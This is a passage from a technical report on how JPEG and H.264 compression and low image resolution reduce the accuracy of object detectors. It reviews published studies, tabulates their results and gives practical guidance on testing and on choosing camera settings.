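At quality 50, each decoded row is 102, 100, 100, 132, 95, 107, 97, 99, so the pole is still visible, with faint ripples beside it. At quality 15, the row is 96, 99, 104, 107, 107, 104, 99, 96, and the pole has become a wide, faint bright band. The finest pattern was lost at quality 15 because it had the largest divisor, even though its coefficient was the largest apart from the block average.

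Contrast matters as much as how fine the detail is. If the same pole were only 10 steps brighter than its background, as it might be at dusk, every coefficient except the average would be a third as large. At quality 15, all of them would round to zero and the block would decode to a single uniform brightness. A bicycle frame or a distant pedestrian in dark clothing is therefore among the first things compression erases.

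JPEG compression makes files much smaller, but how much smaller depends on the image. Gandor and Nalepa compressed COCO's 5,000 validation images and found that the average file was 5.6 times smaller than the raw pixels at quality 95, 15 times smaller at quality 75 and 36 times smaller at quality 25. At quality 25, the compression ratio for individual images ranged from 1.4 to 194.

### What JPEG does to detection

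Gandor and Nalepa tested all 100 quality settings on those 5,000 images. They used nine detectors from the Detectron2 library, two RetinaNets and seven versions of Faster R-CNN, and scored them against COCO's human labels. AP fell slowly and almost linearly from quality 96 to about 40. Below that it fell faster, most steeply near quality 15.

The table gives the AP of four of the detectors on the original images and on the same images compressed at JPEG quality 25. The AP values are lower than those published for these models because Gandor and Nalepa discarded every box with a confidence below 0.5 before scoring. A feature pyramid combines feature maps of several resolutions.

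| Detector | AP | AP, small objects | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 31.6 → 23.2 | 14.1 → 7.8 | 49.7 → 38.7 | 80.7 → 80.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50, feature pyramid | 36.7 → 27.1 | 19.1 → 12.1 | 63.8 → 51.6 | 67.0 → 66.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101, no feature pyramid | 38.5 → 30.3 | 19.1 → 12.0 | 67.1 → 56.8 | 58.6 → 57.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101, feature pyramid | 39.6 → 30.4 | 22.6 → 13.7 | 66.3 → 54.8 | 69.7 → 68.2 |

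All nine detectors kept between 73% and 79% of their AP at quality 25. They kept 78–85% on large objects but only 55–66% on small ones, which span few blocks and consist mostly of fine detail.

Compression mainly causes detectors to miss objects rather than report false ones. Recall fell by 10 to 12 points in all nine detectors, while precision changed by less than 3 points in eight of them. The ninth, Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 and no feature pyramid, lost 4.7 points, so Gandor and Nalepa's description of precision as unchanged is slightly too strong. Ehrlich and colleagues also found that most of the errors JPEG caused were missed detections. Some of the missing boxes may still be in the detector's raw output with scores below the confidence threshold. If a system will process only compressed images, its developers should therefore choose the threshold using compressed validation images.

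False labels appear at very low quality. In one photograph of two bears, a RetinaNet labelled one of them both "teddy bear" and "person" at quality 10. At quality 25 it labelled one bear correctly and the other as a dog, and at quality 30 it labelled both correctly.

Two related studies used fewer quality settings but also retrained the detectors. *On the Impact of Lossy Image and Video Compression* (Poyser, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon, 2020) tested Faster R-CNN on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. *Lost in Compression* (Bhowmik, Barker and colleagues, 2022) tested three detectors: Cascade R-CNN, which refines its boxes in several stages; the one-stage detector FSAF; and the transformer Deformable DETR. It tested them on 1,360 thermal images of people, bicycles and cars, each 640 by 512 pixels. The table gives the detectors' mAP before any retraining, on a scale of 0 to 100.

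| JPEG quality | Faster R-CNN, photographs | Cascade R-CNN, thermal | FSAF, thermal | Deformable DETR, thermal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 70.3 | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| 75 | 68.6 | 81.3 | 80.2 | 80.3 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.2 |
| 15 | 54.5 | 62.3 | 60.6 | 66.3 |
| 10 | 44.2 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 48.9 |
| 5 | 18.7 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 15.2 |

Faster R-CNN's mAP dropped by 22.5% at quality 15 and by 73.4% at quality 5, compared with quality 95. Poyser and colleagues say they averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, but a score of 70.3 is much more typical of AP50 for this detector and dataset. The thermal detectors, scored at an IoU threshold of 0.5, started with a higher mAP and lost more than 80% of it at quality 5.

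All four columns follow the same pattern as Gandor and Nalepa's curves, falling gently down to about quality 50 and steeply somewhere below it. Neither of these two studies includes a setting between 50 and 15, so their results don't show where the steep fall begins. This is a good reason to space test settings closely between 50 and 10, where a small change in the encoder has a large effect.

The evidence doesn't show that one family of detector tolerates compression best. *A Perspective on Deep Vision Performance with Standard Image and Video Codecs* (Reich, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) tested three versions of DETR and three of Faster R-CNN on COCO, scoring each model against its own output on the uncompressed images. With a ResNet-50 backbone, Faster R-CNN lost less mAP than DETR between quality 30 and 80. Larger backbones helped slightly, and below quality 5 every model kept less than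 5% of its original mAP. In the thermal tests, however, the transformer tolerated compression better than the other two detectors at qualities 15 and 10. The two comparisons used different transformers, images and references, so developers choosing between detectors need to test both types on their own footage.

### What H.264 adds

A video codec saves most of its space by storing only some pictures in full. H.264, which is still very common in surveillance, encodes a complete picture (a keyframe) at intervals. It divides each frame in between into blocks of at most 16 × 16 pixels and searches frames it has already encoded for an area similar to each block. It then stores a motion vector, which gives the position of that area, and the residual, which is the difference between that area and the actual block. The residual goes through a transform and quantisation much like those in JPEG.

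The quantisation parameter (QP) sets how coarsely the encoder rounds. It runs from 0 to 51, and the rounding step doubles each time QP rises by 6. The step is 8 at QP 22, 44 at QP 37 and 144 at QP 47.

Many users instead set the constant rate factor (CRF) in x264, an open-source H.264 encoder. As with QP, a higher CRF means stronger compression. The CRF sets a target quality, and x264 varies the QP between frames and between blocks to approach it. QP 37 and CRF 37 are therefore different settings, and testers should report which one they used, along with the encoder and its preset.

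Three kinds of object suffer most from this process:

- **Fast objects.** The encoder can predict a parked car almost perfectly by copying it from earlier frames, so the car keeps the detail it had there. A car crossing the view changes its appearance and uncovers new background. The prediction then fails, leaving a large residual for coarse rounding to damage. By default, x264 also rounds more gently where later frames will reuse a block, which again favours the parked car.
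- **Small objects.** A pedestrian 16 pixels wide may cover a single column of blocks. Most of what distinguishes that pedestrian from a post is in the fine patterns, which vanish first.
- **Dark objects.** Low contrast makes all the coefficients small, as in the example of the pole at dusk, so more of them round to zero. Night footage is also noisy, and the encoder spends part of its data on the noise.

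A single frame can therefore contain a sharp background and a smeared pedestrian. A quality score averaged over the whole frame barely reflects the smearing, because the pedestrian may cover less than 1% of the pixels.

Some cameras use a fixed bitrate, so their image quality falls when the scene becomes busy. Tests for those cameras should vary the bitrate limit, not the CRF, and the clips need to include heavy traffic, rain or other conditions that are hard to compress.

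### Choosing a setting for surveillance video

In *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems*, O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues (2022) tested a YOLOv5 model on 50 surveillance videos. The footage included day and night recordings from fixed, dashboard and body-worn cameras, and most of it was 360 to 1,080 pixels high. They encoded each video with x264 at five CRF values and labelled 5,790 frames. They had trained the model on 229,489 images to find people, bikes and vehicles.

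The table shows their average results. VMAF is a video quality score from 0 to 100, designed to predict how people would rate the picture. The last column shows how much storage one camera would need for 24 hours of video at each bitrate.

| CRF | F1 | Bitrate (Mb/s) | VMAF | Storage per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.89 | 2.32 | 96.6 | 25.1 GB |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 88.2 | 6.8 GB |
| 37 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 79.4 | 3.7 GB |
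| 42 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 67.5 | 2.1 GB |
| 47 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 53.2 | 1.3 GB |

Suppose the operator accepts any setting that keeps at least 95% of the best F1, which is 0.90, so the minimum is 0.855. CRF 37 is the strongest tested compression setting that meets this requirement, and the next, CRF 42, fails. CRF 37 needs about a seventh of the bitrate of CRF 22. A straight line between the results for CRF 37 and CRF 42 crosses the minimum at around CRF 40, but the real curve bends in this region, so an operator who wants to reduce the bitrate further would need to test CRF 38 to 41 directly.

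The peak at CRF 32 probably means little. It is about 0.01 above the result at CRF 22, the study gives no confidence intervals, and a difference of that size could easily arise by chance among 50 videos. Mild compression could still help the detector by removing noise, as O'Byrne and colleagues suggest.

Choosing a compression setting by average F1 is also lenient, because the average can hide poor results on individual videos. Scores across the 50 videos were fairly consistent at the three mildest settings. At CRF 47 they varied widely, with some scenes still usable and others failing badly. The scenes that failed were mostly dark or unevenly lit, and the objects missed included fast vehicles. O'Byrne and colleagues advise against low bitrates for fast objects in such scenes. A camera filming a dark junction at night may therefore need CRF 32, even though the average F1 is acceptable at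 CRF 37.

Bikes lost more accuracy than people or vehicles, which O'Byrne and colleagues attribute to their thin frames. Bikes have little effect on the average F1 because it is weighted by the number of objects, and they account for only 1,633 of the 34,252 labels. If they had that share in every video, a drop of 0.40 in bike F1 would lower the average by only 0.02. In a 544-pixel input, 90% of the missed people had a size radius (roughly the diagonal of the box) of 112 pixels or less at CRF 22, compared with 166 pixels or less at CRF 47. The heavier compression therefore made the detector miss larger people whom it would have found in the lightly compressed video.

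It is safer to apply the floor separately to each class and each scene type, then use the lowest CRF that any of them requires. If the cameras can have different settings, only the difficult ones need the higher bitrate.

VMAF could help transfer the result to another encoder, where the same CRF may cause different damage. It followed detection more closely than PSNR did, since the three settings with good F1 also had similar VMAF scores. O'Byrne and colleagues mention both 80 and 70 as possible limits, but their data show only that detection was good at an average VMAF of 79 and noticeably worse at 67, with no settings in between.

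Systems that use motion between frames may be more sensitive to compression than detectors that examine single frames. Poyser and colleagues tested H.264 on a network that recognises human actions, with one branch for still frames and another for motion. The still-frame branch's accuracy fell only from 78.9% to 74.6% between CRF 23 and 40, then to 44.2% at CRF 50. The motion branch's accuracy fell from 70.1% to 44.9% between CRF 23 and 25. Such a large drop over two CRF steps looks more like a difference in how the baseline was prepared than an effect of compression, but anyone who feeds detections into a motion-based tracker should still test the tracker separately.

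### Why the studies disagree about mild compression

Studies disagree about how much compression reduces detection accuracy, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. At JPEG quality 75, mAP was 2.4% lower in Poyser and colleagues' test and roughly 1% lower in the thermal test. O'Byrne and colleagues found almost no loss up to CRF 37. But Gandor and Nalepa measured a steady decline from quality 96 downwards, and Reich and colleagues reported that even weak compression reduced detection accuracy.

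Reich and colleagues scored each model against its own output on clean input, so every changed box counted as a loss, even where the change corrected an error. They found similar trends with human labels, but checked this only for image classification.

COCO's photographs were already JPEG files before any compression tests. Gandor and Nalepa counted 3,540 of the 5,000 at quality 96, 1,414 at quality 90 and 46 at quality 80. Saving such a file again at the same quality changes almost nothing, because its coefficients are already whole multiples of the divisors. This explains why AP stayed flat between quality 100 and 96. The "clean" score therefore includes some compression damage, and detectors trained on COCO have learned from slightly compressed pictures. Surveillance video has the same problem, since most cameras compress their footage before anyone can collect it.

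A test of mild compression needs raw or losslessly stored images. If none are available, the tester can first shrink large, high-quality photographs to half their width or less, which averages out most of the existing compression damage.

**The order of resizing and compression.** Shrinking an image after compression also shrinks the compression damage, just as it shrinks blur. O'Byrne and colleagues compressed the video at its original size, then reduced the frames to 544 pixels for the detector. Reich and colleagues resized the images to 480 by 640 pixels before compressing them, so the detector received the compression blocks at full size. Ehrlich and colleagues warn that compressing after the model's own resizing or cropping causes an unrealistically large loss.

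Compression lowers a detector's score more when the measure requires boxes to fit closely, because compression shifts the edges of boxes as well as hiding objects. At quality 25, Gandor and Nalepa's strongest detector kept 80% of its score when a match required an IoU of 0.5, but 75% when it required 0.75. O'Byrne and colleagues used F1, which ignores small position errors once a box has matched.

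General corruption benchmarks can't settle the question because they barely test mild compression. ImageNet-C, the classifier benchmark that COCO-C is based on, uses JPEG qualities 25, 18, 15, 10 and 7 for its five severity levels. All five are below the point where Gandor and Nalepa's curves begin to steepen. Becker and colleagues measured a PSNR of 28.1 dB for the mildest level. O'Byrne and colleagues' most heavily compressed videos, at CRF 47, averaged 29.1 dB, so even the mildest JPEG level changes the pixels at least as much as that video compression did.

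Evidence on current detectors is limited. Becker and colleagues tested newer models in May 2026, but their ImageNet-C-style JPEG function covers only heavy compression. The studies with finer steps or milder settings tested models from 2021 or earlier. The curve of accuracy against JPEG quality has had the same general shape for RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN, Cascade R-CNN, DETR and YOLOv5. It will probably have that shape for YOLO26 and RF-DETR too, but the steep part may begin at a different quality. A sweep at qualities 95, 85, 75, 60, 50, 40, 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 would locate it, and would take only 55,000 runs per detector on 5,000 images.

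### Retraining on compressed images

One remedy is to train the detector on images compressed like those it will receive. Poyser et al. and Bhowmik et al. retrained each model separately for each quality setting and tested it at that setting. The table shows the mAP after retraining.

| JPEG quality | Faster R-CNN, photographs | Cascade R-CNN, thermal | FSAF, thermal | Deformable DETR, thermal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
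| 75 | 69.4 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 80.0 |
| 50 | 69.2 | 80.6 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
| 15 | 64.7 | 74.9 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
| 10 | 62.7 | 71.8 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| 5 | 55.9 | 61.3 | 59.2 | 60.6 |

Retraining helped most where compression had caused large losses. At quality 10, it cut Faster R-CNN's loss from 37% to 10.8%. At quality 75, the original losses were small, and the retrained Deformable DETR scored slightly lower than the original.

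In their abstract, Bhowmik and colleagues report an average gain of about 76% from retraining at quality 5, but they divided the gain by the retrained score instead of the original one. Cascade R-CNN, for example, rose from 10.9 to 61.3, or 5.6 times its original score. The "up to 78.4%" in Poyser and colleagues' abstract matches the same calculation for a model that locates people's joints, not for an object detector.

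Retraining can't recover information that compression has removed. Even after retraining, the thermal detectors' mAP at quality 5 was about 36% lower for objects of up to 20 × 20 pixels, 35% lower for small objects and 19% lower for medium ones. The loss was small for large objects. For detecting distant people, who appear small in the image, a better encoder setting helps more than retraining.

O'Byrne and colleagues gained far less, about 1% in F1 at CRF 47. They turned 22,571 COCO photographs into short clips, simulated motion by warping parts of the picture, compressed each clip with a randomly chosen codec and took one frame from it. They also printed random dates and addresses over the images, because the original detector often missed objects behind a camera's timestamp. The new frames made up only about 9% of the enlarged training set and came from several codecs, whereas Poyser and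 colleagues' training and test images had exactly the same compression. Real systems are often closer to O'Byrne and colleagues' setup because their bitrate varies, so Poyser and colleagues' result at a single matched setting is an optimistic estimate.

Ehrlich and colleagues note that retraining needs labelled images and lowers accuracy on uncompressed ones. The tests of Faster R-CNN and the thermal detectors don't measure this loss, because they include no results on clean images for models trained at quality 5 or 15. A complete test covers both the original and the retrained model on both clean and compressed images. Suppose retraining adds 10.2 points at quality 15, as it did for Faster R-CNN, and lowers accuracy on clean images by 2 points. If a camera's images are all either clean or at quality 15, retraining raises average accuracy only when more than 16% of them (2 ÷ 12.2) are compressed.

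Another option is to repair the image before detection. Ehrlich and colleagues put a correction network in front of the detector and trained this network to make the detector's internal features for the repaired image match those for the original. The training needs no labels, and the system can skip the repair for uncompressed images, so accuracy on them stays the same. Across Fast R-CNN, Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and Mask R-CNN, the method helped most at low quality, while ordinary retraining was better at moderate quality. A correction network trained with a small image classifier also worked well in front of Faster R-CNN. However, the correction network has to process every compressed frame, which may be too slow for a camera with a small processor.

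### Codecs designed for machines

JPEG and H.264 discard the detail people are least likely to notice, but detectors sometimes need that detail. One response is to change the encoder's choices while keeping the standard format, so that any ordinary decoder can still read the result. Reich and colleagues describe work on learning new JPEG quantisation tables for image classifiers, and a system called AccMPEG that uses a lower H.264 QP in regions that matter for object detection. Training is difficult because rounding blocks the gradients that a neural network learns from. Developers therefore need a smooth approximation of the codec, which is much harder to build for H.264 than for JPEG.

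A learned codec replaces the DCT and the fixed tables with neural networks, and its developers can train it directly to preserve a detector's accuracy. In April 2024, Reich and colleagues listed three obstacles: learned codecs had no standard, gave users little control over the bitrate, and needed far more computation than conventional codecs. In 2025, ISO and IEC published JPEG AI, a standard for learned image compression that includes computer vision among its uses, and the MPEG standards group has been developing Video Coding for Machines. Learned codecs may still be too slow for cheap cameras, since a standard doesn't by itself reduce the computation they need.

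A machine-oriented codec's quality numbers have no counterpart in JPEG or H.264, so the tester should plot detection accuracy against bitrate for both the new codec and the conventional one, then compare the bitrates they need for equal accuracy. In O'Byrne and colleagues' videos, H.264 needed 0.34 Mb/s for an F1 of 0.89, so a machine-oriented codec would have to reach the same score on the same videos at a lower bitrate to improve on it. The comparison should include at least one detector that wasn't used to train the codec, since a codec tuned to one model's features may discard details that another model uses.

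## Measuring the effect of low resolution and small object size

Compression removes detail from an object but leaves its size in the image unchanged. A distant object, or one seen through a wide-angle lens, covers few pixels, so the detector has little information about it even if every pixel is accurate. An engineer can calculate this loss before buying a camera, but must distinguish four quantities that are all called "resolution".

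### Four meanings of resolution

| Quantity | What determines it | Example: a roadside camera |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor pixels | The sensor | 1,920 × 1,080 |
| Optical sharpness | The lens, its focus and its aperture | At f/2, a point of green light spreads over a disc about 2.7 micrometres wide |
| Ground sample distance (GSD), the width of the scene that one pixel covers | Distance, focal length and pixel size | 2.5 cm at 50 metres |
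| Detector input size | The model's settings | 640 × 640 |

Improving one of these may achieve little if another is the bottleneck. Suppose the operator replaces this camera's sensor, whose pixels are 2 micrometres wide, with one of the same size that has four times as many pixels. The GSD at 50 metres falls to 1.25 cm, but the lens still spreads each point of light over 2.7 micrometres, so detail increases much less than the pixel count. And if the software still reduces every frame to 640 pixels, a pedestrian is the same size in the detector's input as before.

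### Calculating pixels on target

Light rays through the centre of a lens form two triangles of the same shape. The sides of one are the object's height H and its distance D. The sides of the other are the height of the object's image on the sensor and the focal length f. The image is therefore f × H ÷ D tall. Dividing by the pixel pitch p, the spacing between neighbouring pixels, gives the height in pixels:

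pixels on target = (f × H) ÷ (D × p)

A 4 mm lens projects a person 1.7 metres tall, standing 50 metres away, as an image 4 × 1.7 ÷ 50 = 0.136 mm tall. If the sensor has a pixel pitch of 2 micrometres, or 0.002 mm, the image is 68 pixels tall. After the software reduces the frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 640, the person is about 23 pixels tall.

| Distance | Height in the camera image | Height in a 1,280-pixel input | Height in a 640-pixel input |
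|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 136 | 91 | 45 |
| 50 m | 68 | 45 | 23 |
| 100 m | 34 | 23 | 11 |
| 200 m | 17 | 11 | 6 |

The same formula gives the greatest distance at which an object is still tall enough. If a requirement covers pedestrians taller than 40 pixels in the camera image, then with this camera it covers the adult out to 85 metres but a child 1.2 metres tall only out to 60 metres. A lens with twice the focal length would double both distances but show only about half the width of the road.

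Pedestrians are also narrow. A person 0.5 metres wide and 50 metres away is 20 pixels wide in the camera image and 7 pixels wide in the 640-pixel input. Under COCO's area limits, the same person counts as a medium object in the camera image but a small one in the detector's input.

### Why detectors lose small objects

The detector's backbone reduces the picture further by merging neighbouring pixels in stages. *An Analysis of Scale Invariance in Object Detection* (Singh and Davis, 2017) notes that the deeper layers of typical networks have a stride of 32 pixels. A pedestrian 23 pixels tall and 7 wide covers less than one cell at that stride, and about three cells by one at a stride of 8. Neighbouring objects also merge. *You Only Look Twice* (Van Etten, 2018) reports that a standard YOLO model of the time had trouble separating cars whose centres were less than 32 pixels apart. When the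 software shrank an aerial photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 416, the model found none of its 1,142 cars.

Modern detectors reduce this problem by predicting small objects from finer feature maps. Singh, Najibi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scale Normalized Image Pyramids with AutoFocus for Object Detection* that this is only a partial solution, because the finest maps come from early layers, after three or four convolutions, which is too little processing to cope with variation in pose, lighting and occlusion. They cite RetinaNet, which uses a feature pyramid, but whose mAP still drops from 37.8 to 31.9 when the shorter side of its input shrinks from 800 to 400 pixels. A typical COCO photograph measures only 480 by 640 pixels, so enlarging it to 800 adds no detail and helps mostly by spreading each object over more feature-map cells.

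Small objects also lose more IoU from the same position error, as in the earlier example of a 4-pixel shift. For a square box of width w that sits s pixels too far to one side,

IoU = (w − s) ÷ (w + s)

A 2-pixel shift along one axis gives an IoU of 0.67 for a 10-pixel box and 0.96 for a 100-pixel box. To stay above an IoU of 0.5, the large box can be off by 33 pixels and the small one by only 3. Annotators can easily be off by 1 or 2 pixels, so some of the measured loss on tiny objects comes from annotation error. Where an application only needs to detect that a pedestrian is present, it makes sense to report recall at an IoU of 0.25 as well as 0.5.

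### Simulating low resolution

Reducing sharp images keeps the scenes and labels identical, but plain resizing gives pictures that a real camera wouldn't produce. Shermeyer and Van Etten (2018), in *The Effects of Super-Resolution on Object Detection Performance in Satellite Imagery*, explain the problem for satellites. Halving an image's width and height imitates a sensor with a quarter of the pixels behind the original telescope. A telescope designed for that coarser sensor would have blurrier optics. They assumed that designers make each pixel half as wide as the finest detail the mirror can resolve, and approximated the blur with a Gaussian kernel:

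kernel size in original pixels = 0.5 × new GSD ÷ original GSD

Going from 30 cm to 1.2 metres per pixel therefore needs a kernel size of 2. The formula doesn't specify whether the kernel size is the Gaussian's standard deviation or its full width, so a test report should state which the tester used. A cheap or badly focused lens needs more blur than the formula gives.

A realistic simulation has five steps:

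1. Blur the original image to match the optics.
2. Reduce it by area averaging, so that each new pixel is the mean of all the old pixels it replaces.
3. Add sensor noise.
4. Compress the result at its new size with the camera's codec.
5. Let the product's own software resize it for the detector.

Area averaging matters for thin objects. Suppose a pole is one pixel wide and 30 brightness steps above its background, and the image is shrunk to a third of its width. Averaging always leaves a column 10 steps brighter than its surroundings. Software that keeps every third column either deletes the pole or shows it at full contrast and three times too wide, depending on the pole's position.

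Bilinear interpolation can have the same fault. In OpenCV, a widely used image library, it uses only the four nearest old pixels, however large the reduction. When an image 1,920 pixels wide is reduced to 640, each new pixel takes its value from one old pixel, and the other eight in each block of nine are not used. Pillow, another common library, averages over a wider area as the reduction grows. Two systems with a "640-pixel input" can therefore feed their detectors different pictures of the same distant pedestrian, so step 5 should use the product's own code.

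Averaging pixels to lower an image's resolution also reduces its noise. If random noise in the original has a standard deviation of 6 brightness steps, averaging blocks of nine pixels cuts it to about 2. The same camera pointed at a more distant object would still have noise of 6, so to simulate that image the tester has to add noise with a standard deviation of about 5.7 (the square root of 36 − 4). A tester simulating a different sensor with larger pixels should add less noise, because larger pixels collect more light. NRTK's pyBSM can calculate both the blur and the noise.

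Skipping the blur makes restoring the images look easier than it is. Shermeyer and Van Etten halved the resolution of satellite images, then enlarged them again to 4.8 metres per pixel by ordinary interpolation. The restored images reached a PSNR of 38.0 dB without the blur and 34.1 dB with it.

Another approach is to group the labelled objects in real footage by pixel height and calculate recall for each band, such as 10 to 15 pixels and 15 to 20. This needs no simulation, but small objects in real footage are also further away, hazier and harder to label, so the recall curve mixes several effects. Shrinking the same images in steps isolates the effect of size. A tester can compare the two curves to see how much of the loss at long range comes from size alone.

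### Cars and other objects seen from above

Van Etten tested car detection on aerial photographs of Utah containing about 20,000 cars, with an original resolution of 15 cm per pixel. Van Etten blurred and reduced the photographs to twelve coarser resolutions, down to 3 metres per pixel, and trained a separate model for each resolution, including the original. A detection counted as correct at an IoU threshold of 0.25. All the cars had boxes 3 metres wide, so each resolution corresponds to a single object size in pixels.

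F1 was 0.92 for cars 20 pixels wide, 0.87 at 5 pixels and 0.27 at 1 pixel. It fell by 0.10 per metre of ground sample distance (GSD) up to about 0.6 metres, and by 0.26 per metre after that. The car count stayed accurate to a slightly lower resolution, within 4% of the true number down to about 3.5 pixels per car, although missed cars and false detections can cancel out in a count.

A single model trained at 30 cm per pixel lost accuracy much faster as images became coarser, from an F1 of 0.90 at its own resolution. It also did somewhat worse on the 15 cm images, which contain more detail than its training images, so missing information can't explain that drop. The model had learned what a car 10 pixels wide looks like, and cars of other sizes no longer matched.

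The single-model curve matters for most products, because one detector has to handle both near and distant objects. The curve for retrained models estimates how much of the loss training could recover. Even this estimate is favourable for Van Etten's cars, because they are simple shapes seen from directly above, in images with no added noise.

Shermeyer and Van Etten made a harder test from xView, a collection of satellite images at 30 cm per pixel. They grouped its labels into five classes: small vehicles, buses and trucks, boats, small aircraft and large aircraft. They again retrained the detectors at each resolution and required an IoU of 0.25. YOLT is Van Etten's version of YOLO, with a stride of 16 instead of 32. The mAP values are on a scale of 0 to 1.

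| GSD | Average small vehicle, in pixels | YOLT, mAP | SSD, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 16 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 60 cm | 8 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 1.2 m | 4 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 2.4 m | 2 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 4.8 m | 1 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The two studies suggest different minimum sizes. Van Etten concluded that cars of at least 5 pixels give an F1 above 0.85, whereas Shermeyer and Van Etten saw accuracy improve considerably once objects exceeded about 20 pixels. The tasks differ enough to account for this. Finding cars of one size is easier than telling trucks from small vehicles, and xView has many missing and wrong labels, so some correct detections count as errors.

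Neither number is a safe design target for detecting pedestrians from a roadside pole, because pedestrians seen from there vary more in pose and background than cars seen from above. Both studies also date from 2018. Their method still applies to current detectors, but the operator needs to find the minimum size for the detector in use.

### Open-vocabulary detectors on pixelated photographs

An open-vocabulary detector searches for whatever categories the user names in text. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, June 2026) tested 45 versions of six such detectors on pixelated COCO images. At severity s, the researchers divided each image's width and height by 2^s, then enlarged it to its original size by bicubic interpolation. At severity 3, a 640 × 480 pixel photograph shrinks to 80 × 60 before it is enlarged.

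Pathak and colleagues point out that pixelation isn't the same as low resolution, since a very large photograph still has plenty of pixels after an eightfold reduction. Objects also keep their original size in the detector's input, so the test measures the effect of lost detail without the added difficulty of objects covering few cells. The input resembles that of a system that crops and enlarges a distant object before detection.

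The table shows some of the results, with mAP on a scale of 0 to 100. Pathak and colleagues don't state the severity for these scores, but related charts use severity 3. The GLEE models come from the first of three training stages.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | Pixelated mAP | Relative performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World, small | YOLOv8 (convolutional) | 37.5 | 5.3 | 14% |
| YOLO-World, largest | YOLOv8 (convolutional) | 47.5 | 12.6 | 27% |
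| GLEE-Lite | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 42.6 | 23.0 | 54% |
| GLIP-T | Swin-T (transformer) | 46.6 | 26.2 | 56% |
| GLIP-L | Swin-L (transformer) | 51.2 | 34.2 | 67% |
| GLEE-Plus | Swin-L (transformer) | 44.0 | 36.2 | 82% |
| GLEE-Pro | EVA-02 (transformer) | 50.8 | 44.7 | 88% |

Pathak and colleagues conclude that the backbone largely determines robustness, and that transformers tolerate degradation better than convolutional networks. The first claim is roughly right. Relative performance correlated more strongly with model size (0.68) than with the amount of pretraining data (0.35). But GLIP-L and GLEE-Plus differ by 15 percentage points even though both have a Swin-L backbone, so the rest of the system and its training also matter.

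The evidence for transformers is weaker, because the most robust ones are also very large. Swin-L has 195 million parameters and EVA-02 has 303 million, compared with 27 million for Swin-T. ResNet-50 is about the size of Swin-T, and the two detectors with those backbones performed almost equally. A camera with a small processor can't run the largest backbones, so it may gain little from a transformer. A convolutional backbone doesn't by itself explain YOLO-World's collapse, since GLEE-Lite has one too. YOLO-World's 640-pixel input, which is smaller than many of the other detectors normally use, may be part of the reason.

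Relative performance is misleading here in the same way as in the 2019 corruption benchmark. Further training raised GLEE-Plus from 44.0 to 60.3 mAP on clean images and from 36.2 to 42.2 on pixelated ones. Its relative performance fell from 82% to 70%, although it improved on both sets of images.

The choice of test images affected the result as much as the choice of model. Detectors handled pixelation well when an image contained one or two objects, but lost more accuracy as the number rose to about ten. On ODinW-13, a group of 13 small datasets, they kept about 60% of their accuracy at severity 4, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO. Only about 10% of ODinW-13's objects are small by COCO's definition, compared with 42% in COCO. A robustness score from pictures of large, isolated objects is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform on street-camera footage. Mentioning the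 low resolution in the text prompt made almost no difference.

### Training at the deployed scale

If part of the loss comes from unfamiliar object sizes, training on those sizes should recover it. Singh and Davis first tested this with image classifiers. They shrank ImageNet pictures to between 48 and 128 pixels, enlarged them to 224 and gave them to a ResNet-101 trained on sharp 224-pixel images. The smaller the intermediate size, the more accuracy fell. A network built and trained for small images did much better. The original network did better still after fine-tuning on the enlarged pictures, which suggests that features learned from sharp images remain useful for blurry ones.

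They then trained a Deformable R-FCN detector in five ways and tested each version on COCO images enlarged to 1,400 by 2,000 pixels. The table shows mAP for small objects only.

| Training images | Objects included in training | mAP, small objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 pixels | Only those under 80 pixels in the original | 16.4 |
| Several sizes, chosen at random | All | 19.5 |
| 800 pixels | All | 19.6 |
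| 1,400 pixels | All | 19.9 |
| Several sizes (SNIP) | Those within a set size range after resizing | 21.4 |

Training only on small objects gave the worst result, because it discarded about 30% of the examples and much of the variety in pose and appearance. Training on objects of all sizes at 1,400 pixels barely helped, because the large objects became enormous. Singh and Davis's method, Scale Normalization for Image Pyramids (SNIP), resizes each image to several scales and at each scale learns only from objects of a suitable size. Every object is suitable at some scale, so training uses them all. In the 2021 version, a suitable object spans 5 to 15 cells of the feature map.

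SNIP outperformed the best ordinary method by 1.5 points, but it requires the detector to process each image at several scales when deployed. For a fixed camera, a less compute-intensive approach is to train on images resized so that the objects match the sizes in the table of distances above.

Varying training and test image sizes separately shows how much of the accuracy loss is due to a mismatch between them. Varga, Koch and Zell (2022) did this for drone and satellite images in *Comprehensive Analysis of the Object Detection Pipeline on UAVs*. They trained detectors at four image sizes from 256 to 1,024 pixels and tested each at its training size, half that size and twice that size.

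Retraining a general-purpose detector on one kind of footage can make it less accurate on other images. When Pathak and colleagues retrained all of GLIP-T on driving images, its score on that dataset rose from 31.4 to 66.4, but its COCO mAP dropped from 46.6 to 3.0. Retraining it on one set of drone footage and testing it on another raised AP50 from 27.1 to 30.6, but AP over the stricter COCO range of overlap thresholds fell from 20.4 to 18.7. The retrained detector apparently found more objects but drew less precise boxes around them.

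### Larger inputs and tiling

If the camera image contains more detail than the detector receives, the simplest remedy is a larger input. In *When Bigger is Worse*, Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi (2026) measured the effect of input size on current models by training YOLO11 to find rooftop solar panels in Madagascar. They did three training runs for each combination of five model sizes, four amounts of training data and three input sizes (416, 640 and 1,280 pixels).

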